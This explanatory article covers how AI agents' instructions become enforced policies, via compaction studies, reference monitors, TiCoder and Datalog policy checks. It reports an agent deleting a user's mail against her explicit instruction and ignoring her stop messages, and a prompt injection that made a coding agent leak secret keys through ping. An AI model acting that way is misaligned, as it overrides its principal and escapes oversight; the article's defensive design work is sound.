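# Stated and inferred limits: tracking where an AI agent's constraints come from

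## How an instruction becomes an enforced limit

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks actions, such as sending an email or placing an order, and other software carries them out. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal. Principals give instructions in ordinary language and usually attach limits, such as a maximum spend, a list of people the agent may write to, or a requirement to check with them first. A limit can stay in the conversation as a sentence for the model to follow, or software can turn it into a machine-readable rule and block any action that breaks it. The rule usually needs more detail than the sentence contains, and often a model supplies the rest. Once the rule is in force, the principal's own limits and the model's guesses look the same unless somebody has recorded which is which.

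### A limit that stayed in the conversation

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent began deleting mail anyway. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced her posts with a description of her screenshot. Within about two minutes she sent three messages ordering it to stop, the last of them "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent kept issuing commands to clear out everything old. She had to run to the computer that hosted the agent and kill its processes.

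Yue attributed the failure to the size of her inbox. Everything in a session, including each email the agent reads, takes up space in the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. When the window fills up, the agent software compacts the session by replacing its history with a model-written summary. The workflow had run for weeks without trouble on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and she concluded that the summary left out the instruction to wait. This is her own account, and she was not sure it was complete. In a later post, which appears in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she wrote that she had already deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed something.

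Her explanation is at least plausible, because Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, produced the same failure in an experiment. They gave an agent an inbox and the same instruction to wait, let the session grow past 100,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text), compacted it, and then sent a message such as "continue" that authorised nothing. Before compaction, the agent deleted no mail in 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted mail without approval in 30, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction. In a wider set of tests, the summarising models and programs kept 17 percent of such instructions on average, but one commercial model ranged from 6.7 percent in its worst setting to 98 percent in its best.

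Instructions like Yue's are easy to lose because the task makes sense without them. A summary is meant to let the work continue, and "tidy the inbox" is a complete task without the instruction to wait. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports the same pattern in real coding sessions, where compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times more often than specifications of what to build.

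A limit that exists only as text can fail even when the text is in the agent's context, because it depends on what the model does with that text. Better memory is therefore only a partial repair. OpenClaw apologized and wrote the instruction into its memory file as a hard rule, and Wang and colleagues got retention above 90 percent by storing such instructions apart from the summary. But when they restated the instruction in the first message after compaction in another arm of their inbox experiment, the agent still deleted mail without approval in 13 of 100 sessions.

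### The enforcement point

The alternative is to take that decision away from the model. An enforcement point is ordinary software, outside the model, that checks each action before it runs against a policy, which is a set of machine-readable limits on what the agent may do. Security engineers call this software a reference monitor. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, requires every security-relevant action to pass through the monitor, with no way to bypass it. The paper treats the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. The check gives the same result whether the model lost the instruction, misread it, or followed a command that an attacker had hidden in an email.

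In Yue's case the rule would have been something like "no deletion without an approval from the principal". The agent proposes a deletion, the software looks for an approval and finds none, and the deletion does not run. Compaction cannot remove the rule, because the rule does not depend on the conversation. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for writing such policies, likewise lets the agent propose calls but not change the policy or issue approvals.

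The check can go in several places. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a proxy between the agent and its tool server that forwards each call, asks the user about it, or blocks it. OpenClaw has its own check on the machine where commands run. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, when a command needs approval and the approval window is unavailable, the command is denied by default. The commands in Yue's screenshot were of this kind. OpenClaw also has a hard-coded response to a plain "stop", according to readers' comments in Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. None of the messages in the screenshot was that word alone. If the readers were right, the software had a way to stop the agent, but Yue's messages went to the model instead.

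How well an enforcement point works depends on which actions it checks and which ones its policy allows. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to require human approval for many shell commands but let `ping`, a small network-testing tool, run without it. A malicious instruction in a code file could therefore get the agent to read secret keys and send them out in the name lookup that `ping` performs, even though the approval check worked as written. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* states that enforcing a policy does not establish that the policy captures what the user intended, and *Agenra* notes that a monitor cannot enforce a missing rule. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in writing the policy, before it is enforced.

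### One sentence, six fields

A translator, the model or program that turns an instruction into a policy, has to fill in much that the instruction leaves out. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, give the example "Handle my travel", which doesn't specify a spending limit, which airports are acceptable, or whether a non-refundable ticket is all right. They want the resulting policy to specify named resources, permitted operations, limits on value and time, conditions for renewal, and requirements for approval.

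Take a smaller request. An office manager tells an agent: "Order printer paper from our usual supplier, under $200." Each item in the resulting policy is a field, and the table gives six of them, with invented values. (A working policy would also need a field for the product, or the agent could spend the money on toner.)

| Field | Value in the policy | Kind | Where the value came from |
|---|---|---|---|
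| Cap | Less than 200.00 | Stated | The words "under $200" |
| Currency | US dollars | Resolved | The "$" sign, looked up against the currency of the company's purchasing account |
| Supplier | Hartley Office Supply, vendor 0417 | Resolved | "Our usual supplier", looked up in the approved-vendor list |
| Number of orders | One | Inferred | The model's reading of "order printer paper" as a single purchase |
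| Expiry | Seven days from now | Default | A standing rule of the system for all purchases |
| Delivery address | Main office, Oak Street | Inferred | The model's guess, from where the last paper order went |

A stated field has a value that the principal gave explicitly, and only the cap is a stated field. A resolved field has a value that the software looked up in a trusted record, using something the principal said. An inferred field has a value that a model chose by guessing what the principal meant. A default field has a value set by a standing rule that applies when nobody supplied one. The last column of the table is a provenance label, which records the source of each field's value.

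Once the policy is in place, the agent proposes buying eight boxes of printer paper at $23 each, $184 in all, from vendor 0417, for delivery to Oak Street. The enforcement point does not need to understand what printer paper is to apply the policy. It compares the proposal with each field in turn. Every value is within the limits, so it approves the order and records one order used. If the agent proposes a second order, the enforcement point blocks it because the one allowed order has been used, whatever reasons the agent gives.

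The kinds are less distinct than they look in the table. Suppose Hartley charges $18 for delivery, which takes the total to $202. The manager said "under $200" but not whether that includes delivery, so even the one stated field contains a guess. The supplier is a resolved field only if the vendor list marks a single usual source of paper. If the list has two and the model picks the one with more past orders, the value is inferred from records rather than looked up, though the inference may well be a good one.

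### Widening and narrowing

A translator can make a policy too broad or too narrow. Let *W* be the set of actions that the principal's words allow and *P* the set that the policy allows. A field widens authority if it allows an action outside *W*, and narrows authority if it excludes an action in *W*. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes roughly that a translation is correct if *W* and *P* match, but acknowledges that nobody can check this directly, because ordinary language is ambiguous and the boundary of *W* is unclear. For example, the manager never said "once", but most people would understand the instruction that way.

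Suppose the translator treats $200 as a limit on each order but doesn't limit the number of orders. The supplier's confirmation page fails to load, so the agent assumes the purchase failed and tries three more times. The four orders cost $184 each, $736 in total. Each one passes the check, so the log contains only permitted actions. The company finds out when the 32 boxes of paper or the invoice arrives.

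Suppose instead that the translator sets the expiry to the end of the day, and Hartley has no paper until tomorrow. The enforcement point then blocks tomorrow's order, even though it is exactly what the manager asked for, and the office runs out of paper. This error also does harm, but somebody notices quickly because the work stops. Some errors make a limit both too loose and too strict. If the manager wanted the paper at the branch office, a limit that specifies the Oak Street address allows a delivery she did not ask for and blocks the one she did.

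Designers can limit the damage when a policy allows more than the instruction behind it. In the system that *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) describes, the owner of the data sets a maximum grant, and any policy written for a particular agent can only narrow it. The paper proves this under stated conditions. If a company set a similar ceiling of $500 a month on stationery, the runaway agent would get two orders through, totaling $368, and fail on the third. The ceiling would reduce the overspending but not prevent it, since $368 is still well over what the manager said.

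### Why inference cannot be banned

A designer could try to avoid guesses by allowing only stated fields, but the printer-paper policy would then contain only the cap. The software could treat the empty fields as unrestricted, or refuse to act until the manager had filled them all in, which would be about as much work for her as placing the order herself. Lookups and defaults can fill some of the fields, but no trusted record lists where she wants this particular delivery, and a default address is still a guess, made in advance for everyone.

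The law already addresses this problem for human agents. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* summarises American agency law and is written by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers. Under section 2.01, reproduced in *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority to act when it reasonably believes, based on what the principal has conveyed to it, that the principal wishes it to do so. Section 2.02 extends this to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them. Lawyers call the authority that is spelled out express authority and the rest implied authority. In Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), for example, someone instructed to drive a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's behalf, though nobody mentioned petrol. The textbook publisher Lumen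 Learning explains that agents need implied authority because spelling out every duty in advance would take too much effort, and third parties would hesitate to deal with an agent who could do only what had been spelled out.

Implied authority has limits, though. In another of Open Casebook's examples, Paul hires Adam to buy some first-edition books, and the seller slips into the contract a clause that sends Paul's old bullying claims to arbitration. Adam has authority to buy the books but not to sign away Paul's right to a trial over something unrelated, because no reasonable person would infer that from a request to buy books. By the same reasoning, an agent asked to order printer paper can presumably choose the brand but not commit the company to a three-year supply contract. Authority also depends on where the inference comes from. In a further Open Casebook example, an assistant buys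 the boss a coffee because of a magazine article and bills it to the boss. He probably lacks actual authority, since the idea did not come from anything the boss had said or done. An AI agent that picks up a delivery address from a web page is in much the same position.

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes a principal who wants a document delivered by 10 a.m. for at most $100. An agent who chooses a $95 courier over the $75 postal service, because the post has been unreliable lately, has probably acted within its authority. An agent who spends $150 may have to pay the extra $50 itself. But the paper also warns that a software agent is not the same as a human one. Human agents know they can be held liable for overstepping, which makes them more careful when they guess what the principal would allow. Software has no money to lose. A court can judge a guess afterwards,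 but a company that relies on software will want a person or another system to check the guess before the order goes out.

Any system that turns instructions into limits therefore has to settle three questions. The first is how to mark the fields it inferred. The example policy file in OpenClaw's documentation has a rudimentary label. One permitted command has a "source" entry with the value "allow-always", which is the name of one of the choices a person gets when approving a command. The office manager would have no comparable label showing that Oak Street was a guess unless the translator recorded it at the time.

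When a model checks its own guesses, the check is weak. It is even weaker for a self-authored constraint, which is a limit written by the model it is meant to restrict. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a manipulated prompt could then raise that model's own authority.

Some payment systems ask the principal to approve a mandate, a signed set of limits that the agent later presents as proof of authority. Sending her all six fields means she has to review a full form after making a one-line request. Sending only the two inferred fields is quicker, but it relies on correct labels. If the model picked Hartley from two possible suppliers and the field is labeled "resolved", the manager never sees that choice.

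## Letting the user choose between readings of a request: TiCoder

One way to alert the manager to a hidden choice is to show her an example where that choice changes the result. Microsoft researchers built TiCoder, a tool that applies this idea to computer programs, and first described it in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022). Someone who asks a model for a program has much the same problem as the manager, because the finished code doesn't show where the model guessed.

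Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, uses the title term for the general problem of automatically translating what a user informally wants into specifications that a machine can check. A specification describes what a program should do, and its role is roughly that of a policy for an agent. Lahiri distinguishes this from autoformalization, where the source text is complete and the translator has to reproduce all of it in formal logic. A user's request is incomplete, so even a perfectly faithful translation would leave questions open.

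Lahiri arranges specifications by how much of a program's behaviour they cover. Tests, which TiCoder uses, take the least effort to write and cover the least, since each gives only one input and the output it should produce. Next come code contracts, which are conditions that the program checks whenever it runs. Logical contracts, written in languages such as Dafny, can cover every possible input, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that the code obeys them. The most complete specifications are written in domain-specific languages, small languages for one kind of job, and software can generate the program from them. One such system has produced code for reading 20 standard network formats.

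### What "remove duplicates" leaves open

Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], a program could keep one copy of each number and return [1, 2, 3, 4]. Or it could drop every number that occurs more than once and return [1, 3, 4]. The request fits both programs, and a model typically writes the first without mentioning the second.

The example comes from Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, who found it in a standard set of programming problems. The intended answer was [1, 3, 4]. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, reports that GPT-4 wrote a specification for the wrong reading of a similar task from another collection. That collection kept only model-written programs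 that a verifier had proved to match their specifications, but the proof couldn't catch this error because the specification itself described a different task.

Lahiri concludes that "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". In software testing, an oracle is the source of the correct answer that a result is checked against. Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, reach the same conclusion about scripts that administer computers. They argue that this comes from the problem itself rather than from a design choice, since only the user knows what the user wants.

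The claim needs a small qualification for agents, because they can look up a resolved field, such as the supplier, without asking the manager. But no record shows which kind of duplicate removal somebody has in mind.

### Checking a specification against examples

Software can still catch some bad specifications without asking anyone. Lahiri's 2024 paper defines two measures, soundness and completeness, that need only a set of tests, each pairing an input with a correct output. A specification is sound if it accepts every pair. To measure completeness, the software alters each correct output in up to five ways, for instance by dropping an element from a list, and calculates the share of altered outputs that the specification rejects. Both measures are necessary, because a specification that accepts everything is sound but useless. An unsound specification forbids something correct, like a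 field that narrows authority, and an incomplete one allows something it should reject, like a field that widens authority.

One task in the collection asks for the elements that two lists share. The first clause of GPT-4's specification requires every number in the result to be in both lists, and the second forbids duplicates in the result. Human reviewers had given this specification their top grade. For the lists [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], it accepts the right answer, [4, 5], and rejects [6], which is only in the first list. But it also accepts [4] alone and [5] alone, and it accepts an empty list for any inputs because an empty result cannot break either clause. Its completeness score was 0.6. Changing the first clause from an implication to an equivalence fixes the specification, because a number must then be in the result exactly when it is in both lists.

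At the time of writing, Lahiri's prototype could check 64 of the collection's 153 specifications. The scores agreed with the human grades for most of these, but at least two more top-graded specifications were too weak. One was for finding the largest difference between any two numbers in a list. It required only that the result be at least as large as every such difference, so a result of a million would usually pass. Some failures came from a mistake in the tests, where somebody had copied the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125.

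Errors like that show how much the measures depend on the tests. The measures still rely on the user's judgement, which the examples express. For example, the specification includes a clause that no number may occur twice, which the request never mentioned. In Lahiri's 2026 article, a user settles the point by rejecting a test in which [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] share [2, 2]. If the user had wanted [2, 2], the same specification would have been unsound. Examples help because a person can answer a question about [2, 2] far more easily than one about a logical formula.

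### How TiCoder picks its questions

*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes the workflow. The user writes a request, and a model generates candidate programs and tests (100 programs and 50 tests in the benchmark experiments). Each test includes a guess at the right output. The software runs every program on every test, picks the test that divides the programs most evenly, and asks the user whether that test is correct.

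If the user says yes, the software discards every program that gave a different output. If the user says no, it discards every program that gave the output shown. The third answer, "undefined", is for inputs the program was never meant to handle, and it removes no programs. The software keeps picking tests until it has asked a fixed number of questions or runs out of tests. The user then gets a ranked list of the remaining programs and the approved tests, which can also be used to check later versions of the code.

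The software ranks the tests by counting how many programs pass and fail each one, then dividing the smaller number by the larger. Suppose the model writes ten programs for "remove duplicates", of which six keep one copy of each number and four drop repeated numbers altogether. A test requiring [5, 6] to stay [5, 6] scores 0, because all ten programs pass and the answer would eliminate none. A test requiring [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] to become [1, 3, 4] scores 4/6, or about 0.67. Four programs pass it and six fail, so a yes removes six programs and a no removes four.

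The formula ignores programs that crash, which can waste a question. In one task from the benchmark, the top-ranked test used an empty list. Of 80 distinct programs, 8 passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed, for a score of 0.73. The task didn't cover empty lists, so the answer was "undefined" and no program was ruled out.

To test the method on hundreds of tasks, the researchers replaced the user with the known correct program, which answered every question correctly. On MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks, GPT-4's first program was right 67 percent of the time without questions, 82 percent after one yes-or-no question and 84 percent after five. Putting all of the benchmark's own tests into the prompt gave 81 percent. One well-chosen question, with the answer enforced by running the programs, therefore did about as well as a full set of correct examples that the model was only told to satisfy.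 The researchers note that the results with questions are upper bounds because real users make mistakes.

### The study with 15 programmers

Fakhoury and colleagues also tested the method with 15 participants, six from industry and nine from academia, although Lahiri's later summary calls them all professional developers. Each participant did three short Python tasks, each with a different assistant. Every task had five programs, one correct and four with bugs that GPT-3.5 had produced, and the participant had to say which one, if any, was right. The first assistant showed all five programs. The second asked whether two tests should pass or fail, then removed the programs that didn't match the answers. The third showed only the inputs of the two tests and asked the participant to supply the outputs.

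Participants judged the code correctly 40 percent of the time with the first assistant, 84 percent with the second and 64 percent with the third. Only the difference between the first two was statistically significant. Participants also reported less mental effort with either version of TiCoder. They took no longer with either version, though the time differences could be due to chance.

The result is encouraging but narrow. Each average rests on only 15 attempts. The researchers picked the tests in advance and made sure that each would expose one or two faulty programs, so the study didn't test how well TiCoder chooses its own questions. Participants worked from a written task, which they could ask the experimenter to explain. They had to recognise a correct program for somebody else's purpose rather than work out which of two readings they themselves had meant. The programs also came from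 a model that is now several generations old, so the study is weak evidence of how often a current model needs correcting, though it is better evidence of how well people answer.

One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. When the assistant proposed 0 as the answer for [1, 2, 4, 6], every participant agreed. When participants had to supply the answer themselves, half said 3. The researchers note that some people might well have accepted 3 if the assistant had proposed it. This is worrying because a wrong answer eliminates every correct program and leaves the user to choose among faulty ones. The researchers recommend letting users skip a question they are unsure about.

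### Specifications written without asking

Questions take up the user's attention, so it matters how far a model gets without them. Endres and colleagues had models write postconditions, which are conditions that a function's output must meet whenever it runs. They used Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from Java projects with both the faulty and the repaired code. GPT-4 and a smaller open model, StarChat, wrote ten postconditions for each of 840 functions, using the code comments and, in half the runs, the faulty code too. A postcondition counted as catching a bug if it passed all the tests on the repaired version and failed at least one on the faulty version. In one case, a comment gave the maximum number of characters per line, and GPT-4 turned it into a check that the faulty code failed.

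The postconditions from both models and both kinds of prompt together caught 64 of 525 bugs. The best single setup, GPT-4 shown the faulty code, caught 47, but each of its postconditions had only a 39 percent chance of being right for the repaired program. The researchers could discard the wrong ones because they had the repairs. A developer looking for an unknown bug has no repair to check against, and whenever a postcondition failed would have to work out whether it or the program was wrong.

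Models have improved a great deal since 2023, but *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) still found many specifications with little content. The study collected 14,936 verifier-accepted specifications for Java methods, nearly all written by models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.6. Of these, 22.7 percent had no postcondition at all, and only 35.6 percent had a postcondition that scored at least 0.75 on both soundness and completeness. An older template-based tool had the highest acceptance rate, mostly because its specifications excluded every valid input, which left the verifier with nothing to check.

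Spec-Harness, the researchers' scoring tool, also applies the two measures to preconditions, which say what inputs a method may receive. Separate scores are useful because a specification can be too strict in one part and too loose in another, which a single overall score would not show. For a method that swaps upper and lower case, one specification excluded the input "+", which the method handles correctly, and put no limit on the output for capital letters. Its precondition had to be loosened and its postcondition tightened. Coding agents wrote better specifications when they could see the four scores as they worked. OpenAI's Codex produced adequate postconditions for 75 percent of tasks on one benchmark, up from 60 percent, and for 41 percent on another, up from 25 percent. Two other agents improved by less, and three of their four gains could be due to chance.

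The examples behind these scores came from running a program known to be correct, so an agent could see from the feedback how its specification differed from that program. A new request has no such program to compare against, so the user has to judge whether the specification is right.

### When every candidate makes the same guess

TiCoder asks the user only about behavior on which the candidate programs disagree, so it doesn't ask about a guess that they all share. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) shows that such shared guesses are common. The researchers repeatedly sampled programs from three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. One task asked for the maximum value in a list that mixed whole numbers, decimals and text. Every program from Claude returned the largest number of any kind, but the task's tests required the largest whole number.

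Richter and Papadakis call this situation, where all the programs behave alike and all are wrong, detrimental semantic collapse. It affected about 3 percent of tasks in one standard benchmark, over 10 percent in MBPP and 32 percent in a third. In deliberately vague versions of MBPP, it rose above 50 percent. Some of these cases may be ordinary mistakes on hard problems rather than different readings of the request, but TiCoder would miss them either way.

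Drawing more samples doesn't solve this. By the formula Richter and Papadakis use, if 59 programs in a row behave alike, we can be 95 percent confident that the next one has at most a 5 percent chance of differing. That is evidence about what the model tends to write, not about what the user wants. Councilman and colleagues saw the same thing in a task much closer to an agent's work. In the system they studied, a request to copy a file from one path to another could mean copying it within the remote machine, onto it or off it. They meant copying it within the machine, but all six models they tried took the request to mean copying it onto the machine.

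Asking a model whether a request is ambiguous works badly for the opposite reason. According to *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026), models called most requests ambiguous, but only about half of those were. Users who get that many questions will presumably stop reading them.

Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, tries to avoid both problems. A model first lists the points that a request leaves open. For each point, it writes two throwaway programs that are meant to differ only there, and proposes an input. The software runs both programs and keeps the input only if the results differ. For a function that computes the volume of a sphere, it discards a radius of 3.5 because every reading gives the same answer. It keeps a radius of -2 because one program reports an error and the other returns -33.51. The user picks one of the two results, and the software stores the question, the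 input and the answer together. In the terms used for policies, the value is now a stated field whose label comes with a test.

Two models each attempted 40 small tasks, each with one open point planted in it, and produced a usable record for 34 and 36 of them. By comparison, 42.7 percent of 600 test suites that models wrote in the ordinary way contained no test that could tell the two readings apart. Mitsui did not compare the method with TiCoder or try it with users, so the effort it requires of them is unknown. That effort could be considerable, because when models reviewed a requirement for open points, they listed a median of seven, and most had nothing to do with the planted one.

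The stored examples also helped reveal a conflict between rules. One rule in Mitsui's collection was to preserve the type of a number, and another was to reject invalid input. Given the full set of rules, both models began to reject 3.5 as invalid, although the first rule was meant to ensure that such numbers were accepted. Neither model identified the conflict, even though each was asked five times whether the rules conflicted. Rerunning the stored example revealed the problem immediately, because the program now reported an error instead of returning 29.75. This is only one conflict, but any policy with a dozen rules could contain others like it.

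### From programs to permissions

The method suits an agent's limits wherever two readings give different verdicts on a concrete action. For "under $200", a translator could draft one policy that counts delivery and one that doesn't, then look for an order that they treat differently. The paper order that delivery pushed to $202 is one, since only the second policy allows it. The manager can quickly say whether she would want that order to go through. Asking her about six boxes would be useless, because both policies allow them. Nobody has to buy paper to compare the policies, since an enforcement point can evaluate an imaginary order as easily as a real one. But the translator has to make the drafts differ deliberately, as in Mitsui's method. If it merely samples ten policies, all ten may have the paper going to Oak Street.

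However, an imaginary action shows only whether a policy would allow it. The programs in these studies are mostly small functions, and only their output matters, whereas a permission matters because of its effects in the world. Software can easily work out that a policy would let an agent delete all mail older than a year, but that doesn't tell the owner of the inbox which messages she would miss. To learn that from examples, she would have to let the agent delete some mail or have it work on a faithful copy of the inbox.

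Councilman and colleagues decided against tests for their system scripts partly for this reason. Instead, their users confirm a precise restatement of the request in near-English. Their tool can also list choices in the program that go beyond the restatement, such as installing extra software or setting a file's owner. This is close to a list of inferred fields. But their evaluation accepted any program that fitted the restatement, so it doesn't show whether users would spot a bad choice on the list.

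Examples also cover only the cases somebody thought of. That is often enough for a function that sorts or counts, but an attacker can look for a case nobody tried, as with the `ping` command that leaked secret keys. Approving one $184 order of paper doesn't settle whether the agent may buy a $184 gift card from the same supplier. Nor would choosing between two paper orders reveal that the policy has no field for the product.

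## Translating written rules into Datalog and Lean

Organisations write many of their rules long before any agent has to follow them, and they intend those rules to cover cases that nobody has listed. A shop's staff handbook might include the rule "Refunds over $100 need a manager's approval unless the customer is gold tier." This looks much more complete than "order printer paper", since it gives an amount, an approver and an exception. A translator can still get it wrong in several ways, and most of the wrong versions pass automated checks.

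### The refund rule in Datalog

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) introduces FORGE, an enforcement point whose policies are written in Datalog, a logic language originally developed for querying databases. A Datalog rule has a conclusion, then the sign `:-`, then a list of conditions. The conclusion holds when all the conditions hold. Before an agent acts, FORGE collects facts about the proposed action and works out which conclusions follow. If `Deny` follows, FORGE blocks the action. If only `Allow` follows, it lets the action run. If neither follows, it applies the operator's chosen default.

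For a shop that allows refunds by default, the handbook rule could look like this:

```
Deny(a) :- Refund(a), Amount(a, x), x > 100,
           Buyer(a, c), not Gold(c),
           not ManagerApproved(a).

ManagerApproved(a) :- ApprovedBy(a, m), Manager(m).
```

The `Deny` rule blocks action *a* if it is a refund of more than $100, its buyer *c* is not gold tier, and no manager has approved it. Under the second rule, a manager has approved the action if some person *m* approved it and *m* is a manager. If the agent proposes a $150 refund to a silver customer without a manager's approval, every condition of the `Deny` rule holds and FORGE blocks the refund. Once a manager approves it, the last condition no longer holds, so FORGE allows it.

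Datalog treats any fact it cannot derive as false, so FORGE blocks the refund if the approval or the customer's tier is missing from the records, which is the safer mistake. But if the buyer is missing, the `Deny` rule never applies and a $5,000 refund goes through. Even a correct translation depends on complete records, and Palumbo and colleagues say FORGE's guarantee holds only if the facts are accurate.

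### Five faulty versions

Palumbo and colleagues warn that a model translating English into Datalog may omit a clause, add a rule that the text doesn't support, or misrepresent a condition. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) lists similar errors for Rego, another policy language: invented entities, missing conditions, and policies with valid syntax but the wrong meaning. The table shows five errors, each made by changing one part of the refund policy.

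| Fault | Change | What goes wrong | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped condition | `not Gold(c)` is missing | A gold customer's $150 refund has to wait for a manager | A search for each clause of the sentence in the rules |
| Widened condition | `Manager(m)` becomes `Employee(m)` | A trainee can approve a $5,000 refund | A comparison of the rule with the words "a manager's approval" |
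| Narrowed condition | `x > 100` becomes `x >= 100` | A refund of exactly $100 needs approval | A test at exactly $100 |
| Wrong party | `Buyer(a, c)` becomes `Requester(a, c)` | A gold customer gets an unapproved $300 refund on a gift that a silver customer bought | A test in which the buyer and the person asking are different people |
| Invented rule | An extra line: `Deny(a) :- Refund(a), Order(a, o), RefundedBefore(o)` | Nobody can get a second refund on an order, even with a manager's approval | A search for the sentence behind each rule |

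All five are valid Datalog. Dropping a condition makes this policy stricter, because the rule is a prohibition and now applies to more refunds, but dropping one from a rule that grants permission makes the policy looser. If the shop had written "allow a refund over $100 when a manager has approved it" and the translator had dropped the approval condition, the policy would allow any refund over $100 without approval.

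The wrong-party version is both looser and stricter than the handbook. It waives approval when a gold customer asks about someone else's purchase, and requires it when a husband without gold status asks about his gold-status wife's purchase.

### Comparing the rules with the text

Palumbo and colleagues apply two checks that compare the policy with the text. Coverage means that at least one rule represents each relevant requirement in the text. Faithfulness means that each rule is justified by the requirement it supposedly encodes. As with Lahiri's soundness and completeness, a policy needs both, because either is easy to pass alone. But these checks compare rules with sentences, so they work before anybody has written a test.

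How well coverage works depends on how finely the checker divides the text. If it treats the refund sentence as one requirement, the version without the gold exception passes, because it has a rule about refunds over $100. That version fails only if the checker looks separately for the threshold, the approval and the exception. The wrong-party version could pass both checks however finely the checker divides the sentence. `Requester` looks like a reasonable match for "the customer" to any human or model that doesn't know the shop takes refund requests from gift recipients.

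A third kind of check, static analysis, needs only the rules. Software can look for contradictions between `Allow` and `Deny` rules, rules that a more general rule makes redundant, and conditions under which the policy would block a given action. Suppose the handbook also tells staff to refund damaged goods at once. For a broken $150 lamp, the two sentences would produce an `Allow` and a `Deny`, and FORGE would block the refund because `Deny` takes priority. Static analysis can detect the conflict but can't determine which sentence the shop would rather keep. Palumbo and colleagues note that when a check fails, the error may be in the source text rather than the translation.

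Checking for contradictions and redundant rules would find none of the five faults in the table, because the faulty policies contain neither. Asking when the policy blocks a refund is more promising. For the version with the invented rule, the answer would include "when the order has already had a refund", and somebody who knows the shop would probably notice that this rule was invented.

Palumbo and colleagues also tested translated policies on a benchmark of simulated customer service, with hundreds of lines of rules for an airline and a retailer. Averaged over three models, the share of tasks completed rose from 74.7 to 81.5 percent for the airline and from 86.3 to 87.4 percent for the retailer when FORGE enforced the policies. One of the models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did slightly worse with FORGE in both settings. A translation that blocked a lot of legitimate work would have pulled the averages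 down, so these results are decent evidence that the translations weren't much stricter than the written rules. They are weaker evidence that the translations weren't too loose, because a rule that is too loose leaves the agent as free as it was without FORGE.

### Agreement on every decision

These checks fall short of the match between written rules and policy that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* asks for. That standard, which the paper calls mutual entailment, requires the two to give the same decision in every state the system can reach, so a single wrong decision fails the whole policy. All five faulty refund policies fail, and the table gives a counterexample for each. Proving that a policy passes is much harder, because it requires ruling out a counterexample in every reachable state.

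Existing software can often compare two formal policies over every possible case, but here one of the policies is written in English. Somebody has to interpret the handbook to decide whether a platinum customer is "gold tier", or whether the agent can pay back $180 as two refunds of $90. An automated check would have to do this interpreting itself, and the paper concludes that any such check is only probabilistic.

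The paper divides the remaining work into three open problems. The first, grounding, is to fix what the policy's basic terms refer to. Whether the policy matches the text depends on these definitions, which the text rarely gives. `Gold` and `Buyer` are easier to define than "sensitive data" or "trusted site". The second, checkability, is to find out whether restricting how people write the text, or what the policy language can express, would make the probabilistic check reliable enough to be worth combining with strict enforcement. The third, synthesis, is to build translators with a known limit on how far the policy can stray from the text, and with the ability to revise the policy as the text changes.

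### What a successful compile shows

Translation errors can be measured more cleanly in mathematics, since a textbook theorem is usually far more precise than a handbook. Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. A statement that compiles in Lean is well formed, but it may still be a different theorem from the one in the textbook. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often that happens.

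The evaluation used 227 statements from four university textbooks on algebra, topology, and real and complex analysis. Each system had to translate the statements into Lean without proving them. There were no official Lean versions to compare with, and a statement can have several correct translations, so two models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared each translation that compiled with the original and graded it from 0 to 10. A translation passed if both grades were at least 9.

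Their own agent, which ran on GPT-5.2, could search Lean's mathematical library, ask a specialised model for a draft, and see the compiler's error messages. It produced 198 statements that compiled, and the two judges accepted 131 of them. Three human reviewers, who did not know the judges' grades, examined the other 67. By majority, they confirmed 54 as mismatches and found 13 faithful. In a separate sample of 70 accepted translations, an expert found 67 faithful, which is reassuring because one judge was the same model that ran the agent. Based on both reviews, roughly 70 percent of the statements that compiled had the right meaning.

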